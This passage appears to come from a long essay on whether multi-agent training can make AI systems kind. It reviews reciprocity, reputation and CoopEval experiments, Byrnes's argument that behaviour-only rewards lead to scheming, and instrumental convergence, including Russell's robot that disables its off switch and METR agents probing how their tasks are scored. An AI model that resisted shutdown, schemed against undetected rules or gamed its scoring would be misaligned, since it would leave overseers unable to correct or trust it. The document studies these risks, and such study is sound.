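The advantages A₁(t) and A₂(t) measure how much better than expected round t is for agent 1 and its partner. H is the discounted sum of agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, so it is positive if the game has gone well for agent 1 so far. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor.

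Suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and +1 for its partner. If agent 1's advantage in the only earlier round was +1, H is 0.9 and the total is −0.5 + 0.81 = 0.31, so the update strengthens cooperation. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is −1.31 and the update weakens cooperation. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment.

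With this term, agents playing copies of themselves averaged 2.96 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma, while agents trained without it averaged 1.0, the score for constant defection. In an example from Trust-and-Split, a trained agent punished a greedy partner and later resumed cooperating when the partner did. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and the method failed on a model from another family.

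These agents could also pressure other agents to cooperate. Piche and colleagues trained a new agent purely on its own score against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new agent learned to cooperate because it could not score higher by exploiting its partner. Adding such agents to a training population would therefore supply some of the missing retaliation.

The agents treated partners worse if those partners never retaliated. In a game about dividing hats, books and balls, they earned about 134 points per round against an unconditional cooperator, which earned about 103. In Trust-and-Split the scores were 45 and 37, though they varied considerably between runs. An agent that cared about its partners would have no reason to take more from the most generous ones. People who cannot retaliate against an AI system would be in the same position as those cooperators.

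### Cooperation from mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without any special term in the update. They trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The learners did not know which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves and adapt during the game.

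The learners came to cooperate with one another, but they fell into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies or told each learner at the start whom it was facing. Adapting to a partner's behaviour gives that partner some influence over the learner, but a learner that already knows its partner has no need to adapt. Identifying the partner therefore made cooperation fail, even though recognition is one of Trivers's conditions for reciprocity.

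Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They first trained an agent to adapt to many fixed strategies, then froze it and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation the other side's best response but gives the extorter the larger share. Finally, they had two extorters learn by playing each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

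This method comes the closest of these training methods to social selection, because the pressure comes from a varied population and no designer wrote the partner's interests into the reward. But the agents cooperated only because each could make defection unprofitable for the other.

### Partner selection

Agents can also put pressure on one another by choosing other partners. In 2020 Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi let learning agents choose their partners for a prisoner's dilemma based on past behaviour. Although each agent was rewarded only for its own score, the agents learned to cooperate and to retaliate against defectors.

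With the payoffs above, an agent that defects once gets 5 instead of 3. If the others then refuse to play with it for one round and it scores 0, its total is 5 instead of the 6 it could have earned by cooperating twice. Avoidance can therefore deter defection even without any other punishment.

These partners lower the reward of an agent that is still learning, provided they can see the behaviour that should put them off and refuse to deal with it before the episode ends. Customers who abandon a finished model do so too late to affect its training reward.

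### Reputation and gossip

Reputation is harder for learners to use than direct retaliation, because they must agree on what it means. In 2021 Anastassacos and colleagues trained Q-learning agents that had to learn both which acts should earn a good reputation and how to treat agents who had one. The agents often settled on rules that did not support cooperation. They cooperated more when some agents followed a fixed rule and the learners received an additional reward based on how well their strategy would do against itself.

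Language models already have a concept of a good reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in a game where a donor could give up some points so that a recipient gained more. No two agents met twice. In one condition, the recipient could post a public message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The instructions told each agent to pursue its own long-term score. The table gives results for five of the models when the game had no fixed end.

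| Model | Donors who helped, without gossip | Donors who helped, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip also isolated an agent that always defected, and most models coped with two attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 and did not tell the agents which value meant good, cooperation dropped sharply. This resembles the problem Anastassacos and colleagues found among simpler learners.

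Agents cooperated much less when they knew how many rounds remained. Reasoning models then mostly refused to help, even when agents could gossip, while some chat models kept helping though this no longer improved their own scores. The reasoning models' help therefore depended more on being repaid.

Zhu and colleagues did not train the models, so their experiment shows how existing models respond to gossip but not what models would learn from it. *The Reciprocity Gradient* makes this point about such experiments in general and examines instead whether learners can discover reputation-based cooperation from payoffs alone.

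Human groups also contributed more to a shared good when players were identifiable, according to an experiment in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025). Agents with a built-in motive to seek a good reputation reproduced this pattern. Hughes and colleagues' guilt and envy terms would not predict this pattern, because they depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. A drop in cooperation under anonymity therefore shows that reputation matters to an agent, but does not rule out other motives, since people show the same drop.

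### CoopEval

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several arrangements that make cooperation pay. They used four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

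The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each was instructed to maximise its own points.

Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners but saw records of their current partner's past play, sometimes along with the records of that partner's earlier partners. A mediator was a third party to which players could delegate their decision, and it chose an action based on who else had delegated. A contract moved points between players depending on what they did. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

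The table shows the average payoff across the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
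| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

To simulate selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of each model and ran 1,000 steps. Each step multiplied a model's share by e raised to a tenth of its payoff, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. If two models each had half the population and received payoffs of 2 and 1, the first would grow from 50 to 52.5 percent in one step. Selection removed the more cooperative models when there was no repetition, mediator or contract. With one of these arrangements in place, it removed models that failed to sustain cooperation, and 90 to 100 percent of outcomes became cooperative.

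This is evidence against Hendrycks's expectation that competition will favour selfish behaviour, at least among agents that can retaliate or enforce agreements. But as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, selection changed only how common each model was, not the models themselves. The models' most frequent reasons for their choices were maximising their own score and finding the best response to others. Tewolde and colleagues chose arrangements that would work for entirely selfish agents, so high cooperation under them is weak evidence of concern for others. Defection without these arrangements doesn't show that the models lack concern either, since they were instructed to maximise their own points.

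Reputation worked worst, although in theory it can sustain full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, which is the opposite of what indirect reciprocity requires. Reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, although a good reputation should be less valuable then. At least in these games, current models do not seem to reliably reward good reputations.

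### Does more information help?

In CoopEval, showing agents the records of a partner's earlier partners lowered payoffs. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in much simpler agents in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*. They placed 2,500 learners on a grid, and each played a prisoner's dilemma with between 1 and 12 neighbours. Each learner saw how many of its neighbours were cooperating, then chose one action to play against all of them.

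Cooperation was highest with about three neighbours, but it was modest even under the best conditions. With one neighbour, the learners cooperated only when the algorithm made them try a random action. With 12, they switched actions often and cooperated for only one round at a time. On networks where some learners had many more connections than others, cooperation peaked at four connections, and the best-connected learners almost never cooperated.

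Ku and colleagues explain this as a balance between having enough information to notice reciprocity and having too much to learn from. A learner with 12 neighbours has to estimate the value of each action in 13 situations, while a learner with three neighbours has only four. But the number of neighbours also changes the game. A learner must treat all its neighbours the same way, so punishing one defector also punishes every cooperator nearby, and this problem grows with the number of neighbours. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of information.

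*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied how much history models could see without changing the number of partners. It tested seven families of small language models after pretraining, after training to imitate demonstrations, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. Across six games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the final stage.

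One possible reason is that a longer record still shows an old defection, so one agent withholds cooperation, the other does the same, and neither readily starts again. Most of the increase came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The pretrained models are also a doubtful baseline. In one of the games, they helped in 53 to 54 percent of decisions regardless of how much the help was worth, which is close to the 50 percent expected from choosing randomly between two actions.

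These results mean that full records of everyone's conduct may not be the best choice for a developer who wants to recreate social pressure. A small group with short memories may learn to cooperate more easily, but it would be less like the large, changing population that a deployed system meets.

### Who benefits from the cooperation?

The partners in most of these experiments are other AI agents, so agents learn to cooperate with those who can affect their rewards, and these may not include people. For example, two AI agents that set prices for rival shops could cooperate by keeping prices high, at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that better cooperation between agents could turn into this kind of collusion.

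Agents might also limit their cooperation to others like themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told language models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and found that this can lead them to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The effect was much harder to achieve with more than two players. Even a selfish agent can have reason to cooperate with a very similar partner, because that partner will probably make the same choice. An AI agent has less reason to expect this of a person, so this kind of cooperation offers people little protection.

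Developers could include people in the training population, or models that imitate them, and give them ways to withhold help, leave or complain. Agents would then have a reason to treat people well, but only those people and only in ways they could detect. Models that imitate people are cheaper, but an agent could learn to exploit any difference between them and real people.

Social training may also teach skills useful for manipulation. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), language models played games in which some players had hidden roles. Rewards based only on wins and losses did not reliably improve the models' social skills, but adding rewards for reading and influencing other players did. Human judges rated the resulting behaviour as more persuasive. An agent can use these skills whether or not it cares about the people it persuades.

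### Telling concern from strategy

In a repeated game, an agent that cares about its partner may make the same moves as one that only wants to be repaid. The obvious way to distinguish them is to announce that a round is the last. Liu and colleagues did this by giving models identical records of past play and telling them either that the game was about to end or that it had a 99 percent chance of continuing.

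The results depended on the game. When the models shared a limited resource, they held back in 44 percent of decisions in the final round and 59 percent when the game was likely to continue, so some of their restraint depended on the chance of further rounds. In a public goods game, however, they contributed about 74 percent of the time in the final round, even though keeping their points would have earned them more in that round, and 73 percent when the game was likely to continue.

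Cooperating in a final round rules out one selfish reason, but it does not show concern for the other party. The models may have cooperated from habit, copied a pattern in the record or misunderstood the payoffs. A better test would also vary how the action affects the other party. Suppose an agent is in a final round that nobody will record, and must give up 1 point to take the action.

| Action that costs the agent 1 point | Strategic agent | Agent that cooperates from habit | Agent that cares about the recipient |
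|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cooperative action, recipient gains 3 | declines | takes it | takes it |
| Usual cooperative action, recipient gains nothing | declines | takes it | declines |
| Usual selfish action, recipient gains 3 | declines | declines | takes it |

When the benefit moves from one action to the other, only the agent that cares about the recipient switches actions too. Testers could also vary who receives the benefit. An agent might make this sacrifice for a copy of itself but not for a person. It would then have concern for others, but not the kind that people need.

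The test should also take place outside the training games. An agent could face it during ordinary work that does not look like an evaluation, such as when it needs a server that is still running a stranger's job. Testers would also need to compare the agent with the same model before multi-agent training, because the model may have learned some of its consideration for others from human text. If only the version with multi-agent training gave up reward for the sake of people who could neither repay it nor find out, the training environment would have produced more than a strategy for dealing with partners who can retaliate.

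## Would the same pressures produce kindness in a different kind of learner?

Suppose developers recreated all the social pressures of our ancestors' lives. An AI agent would meet the same partners again and again, lose their help if it cheated, and find that news of its conduct had reached everyone it wanted to work with. It would have good reason to treat those partners well. It might still not come to care about them, because the same pressure can affect different minds differently. Soares expects that it would not, and he gives four propositions in support:

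1. Other traits could do the work that kindness did for our ancestors.
2. Human kindness depends on many details of our ancestors' environment and brains, and a mind with different details would probably develop something we would not call kind.
3. Empathy may depend on quirks of the human brain, such as using the same machinery to model oneself and other people.
4. A mind that reflects on its own goals may discard the kindness it has learned.

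### Other ways to do the same work

Soares points out that adopting some of another person's aims is only one way to form alliances and win trust. An agent could instead build a long record of honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with a potential ally. People can hardly do the last two, but software might be able to. Two AI systems that could read each other's plans could trust each other without affection.

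As with sympathetic replies, training would not favour kindness over these substitutes if both led to the same conduct. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes reinforcement learning as selecting patterns of thinking by the behaviour they cause. Training could therefore strengthen a pattern that led the learner to keep promises only because breaking them loses partners.

The same two outcomes were possible in human evolution, which produced a drive to help rather than a talent for calculating when helping benefits the helper. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this happened because these traits evolved before humans were smart enough to solve such problems by explicit reasoning. Byrnes makes a similar argument about pain. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even when they know the injuries will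 harm them later. Knowing that something is beneficial is often too weak a motive, so selection favoured wanting it for its own sake.

Suppose helping gains 3 points on 80 percent of occasions and loses 1 point on the rest. Someone with a drive to help does so every time and averages 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 points. A perfect planner helps only when helping gains points and averages 2.4. But a planner who misses 30 percent of those occasions averages about 1.7. To do better than someone with the drive, a planner must notice more than about 92 percent of them.

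Our ancestors may well have fallen below that threshold, while a very capable AI system could be above it. The same pressure would then produce a drive to help in our ancestors but a strategy of helping in the AI system. A network plans poorly early in training, so it might first learn a simple habit of helping. But helping when it brought no net benefit would still lower the network's reward, and as its planning improved, further training would favour withholding help in those cases.

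### How much detail does kindness need?

Soares lists some of the settings that human kindness requires. People partly adopt others' aims, stay patient for a certain time, notice some kinds of cheating more than others, and have ways to guard against fakers. Each of these could be different in another mind. For example, power corrupts people, and a different kind of power might corrupt an AI system in a way nobody knew to guard against.

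Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to aliens. A species that was good at mathematics before it lived in large groups might have evolved to care about relatives in exact proportion to shared ancestry, and might form other alliances only by explicit agreement, without general warmth. They say they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They still think such care is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI system trained to solve artificial problems and predict human text.

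They also think biology accounts for only part of human kindness. In their reading of history, the Christian belief that God made all people helped end most slavery, and many early societies had no such idea of equal worth. They conclude that developers cannot simply raise an AI system like a child, because the same culture would have affected a different species differently.

The shard theory reviewer who commented on Soares's post wanted engineers to work from the existing mechanisms of human kindness, and thought the history of kindness adds little once they understand those mechanisms. The reviewer did not want to copy everyday human niceness, and thought the hard part was making a system that values other agents at all.

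Another commenter proposed a target that needs far less detail. An AI system could try to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they have, without knowing what those goals are. Human altruism may already work partly like this, since it extends to animals whose wants differ greatly from ours. A critic objected that the easiest way to empower people might be to change them so much that their original goals disappeared. The commenter answered that it would be easier for the system to make itself smarter. The critic agreed and thought the idea might make the problem somewhat easier.

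Soares's list shows that kindness can vary in many ways, but it doesn't show that most versions would be bad for us. People differ widely in patience, trust and tolerance, and most still count as kind. However, they all have human brains, so they cover only a small part of the range Soares has in mind. The proposition needs a direct argument that small differences would have large effects, which another commenter asked for.

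### Empathy as a shortcut

Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of why people wince at another person's injury depends on people using their own brains to model similar ones. They guess that natural selection later reused the machinery for modelling others to let people think about themselves. If the same machinery does both, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause the person imagining it some pain too.

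They argue that gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters, cannot use this shortcut in the same way. A network cannot work out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining its own toe, or predict what people will find funny by asking what amuses it, so it has to model something unlike itself. Soares adds that an AI system might have no single equivalent of pain, because many separate parts could serve the functions that pain serves in people. Imagining a person's pain would then have no obvious counterpart to trigger in the AI.

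Yudkowsky and Soares call their story oversimplified, and Soares offers his version only as an example of how much can depend on a mind's design. The shard theory reviewer replied that if empathy requires a particular design, engineers can treat that design as a requirement. The reviewer also expected AI systems to model themselves and others with the same machinery, because learning systems take shortcuts.

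Language models provide some evidence for this reply. In Anthropic's study of emotion vectors, the same vectors responded to the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters. But a system can represent someone's distress without giving it any weight. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that a learner treats two similar situations alike only temporarily if just one of them brings a penalty. A learner might at first react to a friend's pain as it does to its own. If only its own pain lowered its reward, it would learn to tell the two apart and stop reacting to the friend's. On this argument, empathy lasts only if something keeps making the friend's pain matter to the learner.

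### What might reflection remove?

A system might learn some kindness but apply it inconsistently. Soares imagines one that is nice when it thinks about particular people but recommends ruthless behaviour when it thinks about game theory in the abstract. If it noticed the conflict, it might side with the game theory and replace its kindness with other tools that do the same job. Another system might be nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could remove that inconsistency by being nice to distant people too, or by no longer being nice to anyone.

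People do not always act on their stronger impulse either. Someone who enjoys mocking opponents but has a slight doubt about it may think it over and stop. Soares admits that each of his AI examples is implausible on its own, but he argues more broadly that small differences in how a mind settles its conflicts can lead to large differences in behaviour.

The main reply, from the shard theory reviewer, was that an agent that already values altruism for its own sake, and approves of doing so, would try to avoid any solution it expected to remove that value. For example, a parent would refuse a pill that ended their love for their children, even if it made their life more orderly. Another commenter asked by what standard the agent would choose new ends. If it is only removing conflicts between means, it has no reason to change its ends.

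These replies are persuasive for an agent that already values kindness for its own sake, but they do not explain how an agent comes to value it that way. The reviewer conceded that it is probably hard to connect a value to a system's reflection firmly enough to make the value permanent. A system that started reflecting while its kindness was still partly a means to other goals could drop it without giving up anything it valued.

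### Evolution and learning work at different levels

The comparison between human evolution and AI training may be misplaced, because natural selection shaped the brain's reward system, which then trained each person during their lifetime.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the rewards | natural selection, over many generations | developers, when they design the training |
| What the rewards train | a brain, over one lifetime | a network, over a training run |
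| What earns reward | food, warmth and, on Byrnes's theory, other people's feelings | a passed check or a rater's preference |

Social selection belongs in the first row because it favoured some reward systems over others. Training agents among partners who can retaliate adds pressure in the second row, so it resembles a strict upbringing more than it resembles our evolutionary history.

Growing up among others is not always enough to make someone kind. Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and that the rest are sociopaths or similar. These exceptions usually grow up with much the same punishments, gossip and choosy friends as everyone else. Byrnes thinks they differ because their innate social rewards are weak or missing. Upbringing may also contribute to such traits, but these cases suggest that the effect of social pressure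 depends on what the learner already finds rewarding.

Developers could copy the first row too, by letting many reward systems compete and keeping those whose agents did best socially. Byrnes agrees with Soares that this kind of blind search would be a bad way to make AI systems nice. He would rather find out which rewards make people kind and then write something similar into the reward function, the part of the program that assigns rewards.

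### Approval Reward

Byrnes's main candidate is an innate reward he calls Approval Reward. It responds most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. A person feels good when the other seems pleased and bad when the other seems displeased, especially if the other is a friend or someone they admire. The reward also extends to imagined approval, so a person can feel proud of keeping a promise by picturing what a friend would think of it.

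In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes uses this to explain why people carry out long plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been a doctor, so past rewards from that job cannot be the motive. He thinks the student gets an immediate reward from pride in a plan that others admire.

A reward for imagined approval needs a special mechanism, which he illustrates with the example of a spider. A genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding nearby. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He proposes that the brain learns which thoughts accompany seeing a spider, and that these thoughts then trigger the penalty. In the same way, the thought of a friend's disapproval could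 trigger a penalty even when the friend is far away.

On this theory, approval also determines much of what people want to want. They try to have the desires their friends and heroes would admire, and are often happy for their goals to change. Byrnes expects an AI system without Approval Reward to keep its goals when it reflects, because wanting something is a reason to keep wanting it. He expects reflection to change a system with Approval Reward at least as much as it changes people. Soares's worry about reflection might therefore apply most strongly to AI systems whose kindness works like ours.

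### Rewards for conduct and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour or the state of the world. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he applies the term to almost every reward function in use. An automatic checker evaluates only the finished answer, and the reward model in human-feedback training evaluates only text. Such a function can penalise only the lying it detects. This is why, in his example of a robot trained with a secretly pressed reward button, he expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules.

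One objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", so a network should learn the simpler rule. Byrnes replies that networks easily learn exceptions that affect reward. For example, a game-playing system can learn to avoid touching the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

Developers could also set traps, in which a system seems able to break a rule unseen, and penalise it for trying. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. The prisoner still wants to be free, and would leave if a riot opened the gates. A system might similarly learn to recognise traps but still want to break rules when it could get away with it.

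A reward that responds to thoughts could work differently, by penalizing a harmful act even when nobody witnesses it. Byrnes imagines a powerful being who offers him a small present for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. On his theory, the thought of pressing the button would immediately feel bad.

Today's language models do not seem to want to launch coups, even though they have had plenty of behaviourist training. Byrnes responded that human-feedback training is a weak form of reinforcement learning, since most of the models' abilities come from pretraining and developers limit how far the feedback can change them. He was less reassured by outcome-based training, because models trained that way had already lied and cheated.

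Rewarding thoughts is not necessarily safe either. Some AI systems already receive a curiosity reward that depends partly on their internal state, and Byrnes thinks this reward makes them harder to align. People can also manipulate their own Approval Reward. One reader of his work reported replacing his imagined judge with a fictional character he chose, and then feeling proud of selfish acts. An AI system might do this more thoroughly, and Byrnes is strongly concerned that Approval Reward would not work in a very capable system.

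### How good is the evidence for Approval Reward?

Approval Reward is a hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes thinks it comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, partly by analogy with hunger. One known group is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each inhibits the other. He suggests a similar pair for treating someone as a friend or an enemy, but to his knowledge nobody has identified these cells. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says the theory needs experimental data, especially on how neurons connect, "to ground the armchair hypothesizing". His views are still changing. In a June 2026 note on *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier post about social feelings, he wrote that very little of it still seemed worth reading.

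People follow norms even in private, which fits the theory but does not confirm it, because they could be acting from habit or a lingering fear of discovery. Byrnes's observation about teenagers is stronger evidence. He says 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds, although adults have far more power to reward and punish them. If he is right, young people respond more to the opinions of those they admire than to the power of adults. But the observation is informal, and 13-year-olds could also be copying slightly older teenagers to be accepted by them.

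Research on norms partly supports him. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and so helped pass on norms. This supports the idea that actual approval is rewarding, but not that imagined approval is, or that the brain has a dedicated circuit for it.

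In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the prevailing view that people genetically inherit mental and motivational mechanisms specialised for norms. She argues that the evidence better supports an account based on cultural evolution. If culture contributes more to norm psychology than Byrnes supposes, an AI system might need less built-in social motivation to learn norms. Developers would still need to know which abilities and motives children have when they start learning them.

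### How a drive can outlive its purpose

The philosopher Richard Joyce stresses that the output of an adaptation need not be adaptive. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its carriers reproduce. A taste for sugar helped people when sweet food was scarce, and they still have it where sugar is plentiful and harmful. People also campaign against factory farming, even though pigs will never repay them. Their concern comes from drives that evolved for other purposes, and it need not help them survive or reproduce.

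Kindness in an AI system could outlast the pressures that produced it. A system might learn to care about people while they could still reward or punish it, and keep caring after they no longer could. It might also learn to care about other AI agents in a way broad enough to include people. Both remain possible even if kindness to people would not benefit a powerful AI system.

If a person has an innate reward for helping, that reward reinforces the habit even when the recipient can do nothing in return. A network's learned habit of helping may lack this support, because its reward usually comes from outside. Suppose an agent learns to help simulated people who can retaliate, and then trains on tasks where helping powerless people lowers its score by 1 point. The new training will gradually make helping less likely. If developers stop training before that second stage, the parameters stay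 fixed and the agent may go on helping.

Byrnes has considered protecting desires by stopping the process that updates them. He thinks freezing them all at a set time is too crude. Blocking only certain updates might work better, but the system would then have to apply its old desires to situations it never encountered in training, and he has no solution to the problems this would create.

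## Does the absence of social selection also remove hostile drives?

The social pressures that may have made our ancestors kind also favoured status-seeking, jealousy, spite, revenge and hostility to outsiders. A system that never went through social selection would have no history of selection for kindness or for these other drives. Some scientists find this reassuring, because they think a machine with no evolved drive to dominate has no reason to turn against people.

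### Contests for rank

Animals fight over rank when winning brings more offspring. The hawk–dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s, shows how common fighting should become. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove retreats from any attack. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, so each averages (V − C)/2. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize, and two doves average V/2 each.

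If V is greater than C, selection favours hawks whatever the other animals do. If V is smaller, the share of hawks settles at V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, 40 percent of the animals are hawks.

Only the strongest male elephants can mate with receptive females, so males have much to gain from winning fights. Selection can therefore give animals a drive to seek rank for its own sake. Jealousy could have evolved in a similar way if it led people to keep rivals away from their mates.

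### Kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders

Rivalry between groups may have produced hostility and kindness together. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 adults of one generation. Two inherited traits give four types of people:

| | Altruist | Non-altruist |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial (hostile to other groups) | helps the group and fights for it | hostile, but does not fight |
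| Tolerant | helps the group and gains from peaceful contact | gains from peaceful contact only |

An altruist gives up 0.01 units of payoff to produce 0.02, which the whole group shares, so the altruist gets back less than 0.001. Peaceful contact with another group earns a tolerant person up to 0.026 and a parochial person nothing. Tolerant non-altruists therefore do best within a group.

War can reverse this. Suppose 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another are tolerant. The probability that they meet peacefully is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and otherwise the meeting is hostile. The probability that a hostile meeting leads to war equals the difference between the groups' shares of fighters, so it is 0.3 if those shares are 10 and 40 percent. War kills 14 percent of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger group wins, 75 percent of the losing group's survivors also die (2.5 times the difference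 in shares), and the winners' children replace them.

The simulated population was usually either warlike or peaceful. In the warlike state, about two thirds of people were parochial altruists and three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, 4 percent of people were parochial altruists, 24 percent of meetings were hostile, and most people were tolerant non-altruists. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread without the other.

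Fighting left parochial altruists worse off, even after counting their share of the gains from victory. They spread because evenly matched groups avoided war, so the groups they defeated usually had fewer parochial altruists. Conquest also gave the winners room to expand, which relieved the local competition that cancels the benefits of altruism in Taylor's model.

The warlike condition did not require implausible amounts of killing. War killed 3.6 percent of the population per generation, less than a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles cite for early humans. But they acknowledge that nobody has found gene versions like those in the model, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. The model shows only how kindness and hostility could have evolved together. If they did, a system without this history would lack a common source of both.

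### Why some scientists are reassured

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns do, but neither makes it want to dominate. They conclude that because AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

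Zador and LeCun cite other intelligent animals to support this. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, although the males of both species fight over mates. This is good evidence that intelligence alone does not produce a drive for rank, but it does not show what a system with a different kind of goal would do.

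The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same distinction in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Natural selection combined reasoning in humans with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, but he sees no law that would make every intelligent system ruthless.

### Harm without hostility

The main reply is that a system may seek power even if it has no drive for power. Omohundro (2008), an early paper on the subject, argues that a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. The robot would do these things because it can't play chess while turned off, and more computing power would help it play better.

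Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. Instrumental goals such as staying in operation and gaining resources help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an exchange in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Zador and LeCun with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, leaving the button alone earns 0.99 on average and pressing it earns 1. The robot's best plan is to press it, even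 though it has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards. In the example, a penalty of 0.02 for disabling a person would be enough to deter the robot, but if the chance of being switched off were 50 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5. Designers would also have to anticipate other ways to avoid shutdown. Zador suggested that a very powerful robot could put a forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone, which a penalty for hurting people would not prevent. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

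LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in drives, because solitary animals such as orangutans would otherwise try to dominate others. But an orangutan that lives mostly alone has little to gain from dominance, so its behaviour is weak evidence about an agent that would gain a lot. His argument that the robot has no reason to stay switched on once it has delivered the coffee is stronger, because an instrumental goal lasts only as long as it serves the final one. However, a final goal such as earning as much money as possible is never complete, so an agent pursuing it would still have a reason to stay on.

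Both sides can be right, because Zador, LeCun and Pinker mainly describe what a system wants for its own sake, while Russell describes what it might do as a means to another goal. A system with no interest in rank could still disable its off switch. The agents in METR's investigation may be a mild example, since most of those METR examined seem to have joined the unsanctioned effort to learn how their tasks would be scored.

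The difference affects how people could respond. A person who wants revenge may pursue it at great personal loss, whereas a system that resists people only as a means to a goal should stop when resistance no longer helps. But submission, which would satisfy a rival who only wanted rank, might not satisfy the system. If people's land or energy were still useful to it, it would have the same reason to take these resources as before.

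### From useful to catastrophic

Instrumental convergence does not by itself show that AI systems will seize power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

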